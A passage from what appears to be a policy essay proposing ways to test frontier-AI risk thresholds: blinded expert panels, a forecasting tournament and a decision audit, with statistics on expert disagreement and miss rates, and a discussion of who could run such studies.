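Before opening any files, each expert states the highest yearly probability of a specified harm that they would accept. For each file, they then estimate the probability that the model would cause this harm without extra safeguards, and say whether it has crossed the threshold. Four invented experts might answer as follows:

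| Expert | Estimated probability of harm | Highest acceptable probability | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | Yes |
| B | 2% | 5% | No |
| C | 10% | 5% | Yes |
| D | 0.5% | 1% | No |

A study that collected only verdicts would report an even split. The other answers show that A and B agree about the model but not about how much risk to accept, while B and C would accept the same risk but disagree about the model. A and C reach the same verdict even though their estimates differ fivefold.

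Researchers can measure how much each kind of disagreement contributes. If P is an expert's estimate and L is the highest probability they would accept, the expert should say "crossed" when log P − log L is above zero. Across all the experts, the variance of this difference is

Var(log P) + Var(log L) − 2 Cov(log P, log L)

The last term, the covariance, is zero if experts' estimates are unrelated to their tolerance for risk. Suppose this is true, and that the standard deviation is a factor of ten for their estimates and about a factor of three for their acceptable levels. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the variances are 1 and about 0.25, so disagreement about facts accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the total.

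Asking for the acceptable level first makes it harder for experts to choose a level that fits the verdict they want. Virologists also have no special authority on how much risk society should accept, so the researchers could put that question to regulators and members of the public too. Similarly, Richard Jaeger, who invented a pass-mark method that Cizek describes, wanted a separate panel from every group with a legitimate interest in the result.

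The examination studies suggest using at least three panels. *Angoff anchor statements*, a paper on the Angoff method, reports simulations in which pass marks were most precise with 15 judges, including both experts and non-experts. Three panels of that size would need 45 people. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its ransomware study and recruited nine. At that rate, a study needing 45 people would have to invite about 215.

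The panels should record their answers privately before any discussion. *Insights into the Angoff method* cites a study in which discussion brought judges' estimates closer together but no closer to candidates' actual results. The malware pilot had a similar problem, because each group settled on its own reading of the evidence.

Researchers could add some checks to the files themselves:

- Half the experts could apply the developer's wording, such as "significant help", while the others apply a precise version. Better agreement with the precise version would mean that vague wording had caused part of the disagreement.
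- A few files could appear twice in different formats. Experts who contradict themselves can't be expected to agree with anyone else.
- Some experts could see an altered file in which novices did four times as well with AI instead of 1.2 times. Experts who give the same answer either way aren't using the evidence, like the school that rated nearly every question at 50 per cent.

Blinding won't always work. Anyone who follows the field would recognise the model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The researchers should therefore ask the experts afterwards to guess each model's identity, and should check whether the results differ when the guess was correct.

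The charge of instability would gain strong support if the panels' typical estimates still differed tenfold or more on the precisely worded files, and if their verdicts agreed little better than chance even when the researchers applied the same acceptable level of risk to everyone. The charge would be much weaker if, under the same conditions, the verdicts agreed well and the typical estimates differed only about twofold or threefold. These figures are suggestions, but the researchers would need to set their cutoffs before seeing any answers.

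The experts might also agree about the probabilities and disagree only about how much risk is acceptable. The science would then be mature enough for the threshold, and someone with the authority would have to choose the level, as governments do with speed limits.

### A forecasting tournament

A forecasting tournament would test whether anyone can predict when models will reach a threshold. Its questions should be about measured results rather than a company's declaration that its model has reached a threshold, because the declaration also depends on the company's lawyers and commercial plans. For example, forecasters might predict when a model will first double novices' success rate at a specified laboratory task. Before the forecasting starts, an outside body would write the test, measure how well novices do without AI, and publish that figure, which the virology panel had to guess. The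 body would then test new models every three months with their safeguards off, and keep the test material private so that developers couldn't train on it.

Biologists, security experts, professional forecasters and company staff could enter a forecasting tournament, with a simple extrapolation of past scores as a further entry. Each entry would give a probability for every possible date. The organisers would choose the scoring rule in advance, because different versions of the Brier score can rank forecasters differently.

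Developers mainly need to know whether they would have had enough warning. If safeguards take a year to build, and a developer thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should start building once the chance of a crossing within a year exceeds 10 per cent. After each crossing, the organisers could look up a forecaster's estimate from a year earlier and count it as a warning if it was above 10 per cent. They would also have to count false alarms, because a forecaster who always said 100 per cent would never miss a crossing.

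If neither experts nor the extrapolation gave warnings more often before real crossings than at other times, critics could fairly say that setting thresholds in advance doesn't provide the time it is supposed to. If warnings came before most crossings and rarely at other times, that would be evidence against that criticism. It wouldn't matter much which source the warnings came from, because a developer can use either. A successful tournament still wouldn't show that a threshold is in the right place, because people can also forecast the date of a harmless event.

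Even a tournament with many questions may provide little independent evidence, because a general jump in AI ability can settle several of them at once. If n questions have an average correlation of r with one another, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 30 questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is only about three. The organisers could reduce this problem by running the tournament for several years and asking about order as well as dates. Whether models will double novices' success in the laboratory before they can reliably break into a well-defended network depends less on the overall speed of AI progress.

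### A decision audit

An audit would check whether the models that triggered thresholds in the past were the ones that turned out to be dangerous. The auditors would first list every threshold decision that a group of companies made over some period, so that they did not study only famous cases. The list would include routine decisions not to trigger a threshold, because every missed dangerous model would be among those cases and companies have little reason to publicise their misses.

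The auditors would then write down what would count as danger before anyone gathered the later evidence. For a biological threshold, the criterion might be a trial in which AI with its safeguards off at least doubled novices' success rate. They would also need a rule for trials that are too small to be conclusive. The result of the Active Site trial, for example, should count as "unclear" rather than as proof of safety.

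After that, two teams would work separately. One would read only documents from before each decision and judge whether the threshold, as worded at the time, should have been triggered. The other would examine the later evidence and classify the danger as present, absent or unclear, without knowing what the company had decided. Keeping the teams apart would protect the first team's judgements from outcome bias.

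Reviewers who remember a case from the news will still know how it turned out. The auditors could recruit reviewers from aviation or drug regulation, who may know less about the cases. The auditors could also audit future decisions. Companies would deposit their evidence, reasons and predictions with an outside body on the day they decided, and the reviewers would finish their work before anyone knew the outcome.

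Suppose the audit covers ten triggers and 20 decisions not to trigger. If the danger was present after six of the ten triggers and one of the 20 other decisions, crossing the threshold did indicate higher risk. If it was present in two of the ten and four of the 20, the rate was 20 per cent either way, and the critics would be right that crossing the threshold was unrelated to risk. If most cases were unclear, the audit would support the view that the science is immature, but it would not show that the thresholds were wrong.

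The two teams' findings could also differ. A company might have applied its threshold correctly every time even though the threshold had no connection with danger, in which case it needs a new threshold. Or it might have ignored a good threshold, in which case it needs better enforcement. An audit that recorded only the outcomes would not distinguish these failures.

### How many decisions would be enough

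A clean record over a few decisions proves very little. If a company's true miss rate is m, meaning that a share m of its decisions not to trigger are mistakes, the chance of finding no misses in n such decisions is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Decisions with no misses | True miss rate could be as high as |
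|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A company with no misses in ten decisions might still have a true miss rate as high as one in four. A single miss would raise that upper limit to about 39 per cent.

Few decisions are available to audit. METR's comparison of safety policies lists only 12 companies. If each made five decisions a year not to trigger, an audit could cover 60 in one year, enough to bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to 5 per cent if it found no misses. But several might concern successive versions of one model, judged by the same staff with the same tests, in which case the 60 would provide less evidence than 60 independent decisions. Many would also concern models that nobody considered dangerous, and these easy cases could make the miss rate look low without showing how well a company handles hard ones.

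Even a miss rate of 5 per cent might be too high, since across 60 decisions a year it would leave three dangerous models without the safeguards they needed. The audit could expose a bad threshold fairly quickly, because a handful of misses in 30 decisions would be alarming. Showing that a threshold is very reliable would take many years.

The blinded panel has less of this problem because researchers can show one file to many experts and create altered versions of it. That is a good reason to start with the panel, although it can show only whether experts agree, not whether they are right.

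### Who could run the studies

A university could begin a blinded panel with published system cards, without any company's permission. If 45 experts spent an hour on each of 30 files at $200 an hour, their time would cost $270,000, about 0.2 per cent of the estimated cost of one training run at the American compute threshold.

However, system cards leave out much of what the companies know. *Frontier AI Auditing* (corresponding author Brundage, 2026) starts from the problem that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the closest precedent for the access a full study would need, although Anthropic then redacted most of the key evidence.

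The terms of access would therefore matter as much as the design. The experts would need to see the same evidence as the company's decision-makers and to test a version of the model without its safeguards. The company could reasonably remove trade secrets from the final report, but it shouldn't be able to remove a verdict or a probability, or to withdraw after seeing the results. Both sides would have to agree to these terms before the study began, when neither knew which side the findings would favor.

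Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could run the tests for a tournament, and they may have intelligence about attackers that companies lack. Independence is harder to secure because the field is small and people move between employers. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A study should include reviewers from outside AI and publish everyone's financial interests.

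*Trust but Verify* gives governments a reason to support such work. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad rules but waiting may expose people to serious harm. It presents California's SB 53 as partly a way out of this dilemma, because the law makes companies disclose evidence about risks and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

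Because companies don't choose which outcomes appear in incident reports, auditors could use the reports to check whether models that companies had rated as more dangerous were later involved in more, or worse, incidents. They would have to adjust for the number of users and for safeguards, since a dangerous model with good safeguards may cause fewer incidents than a weaker one with none. The reports would also miss some of the most useful cases, because the law defines an incident so narrowly that it left out the Hugging Face hack.

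The companies have begun to ask for common thresholds themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which is pretraining loss on a different scale, and other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman had also backed independent auditors.

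In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is too harsh, since a requirement to prove safeguards first could stop a company. But as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out, OpenAI hasn't said where the first threshold would be or what evidence would be enough to pass it. The first check is supposed to be about how well people can monitor a model, and nobody knows whether different reviewers would reach the same verdict.

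A blinded panel study would be useful here because the companies haven't yet committed to a numerical threshold. Researchers could give separate panels the monitoring evidence for several existing models and ask each panel where it would set the threshold. If the panels disagreed widely, the companies could improve the test or the wording before any release depended on the threshold.
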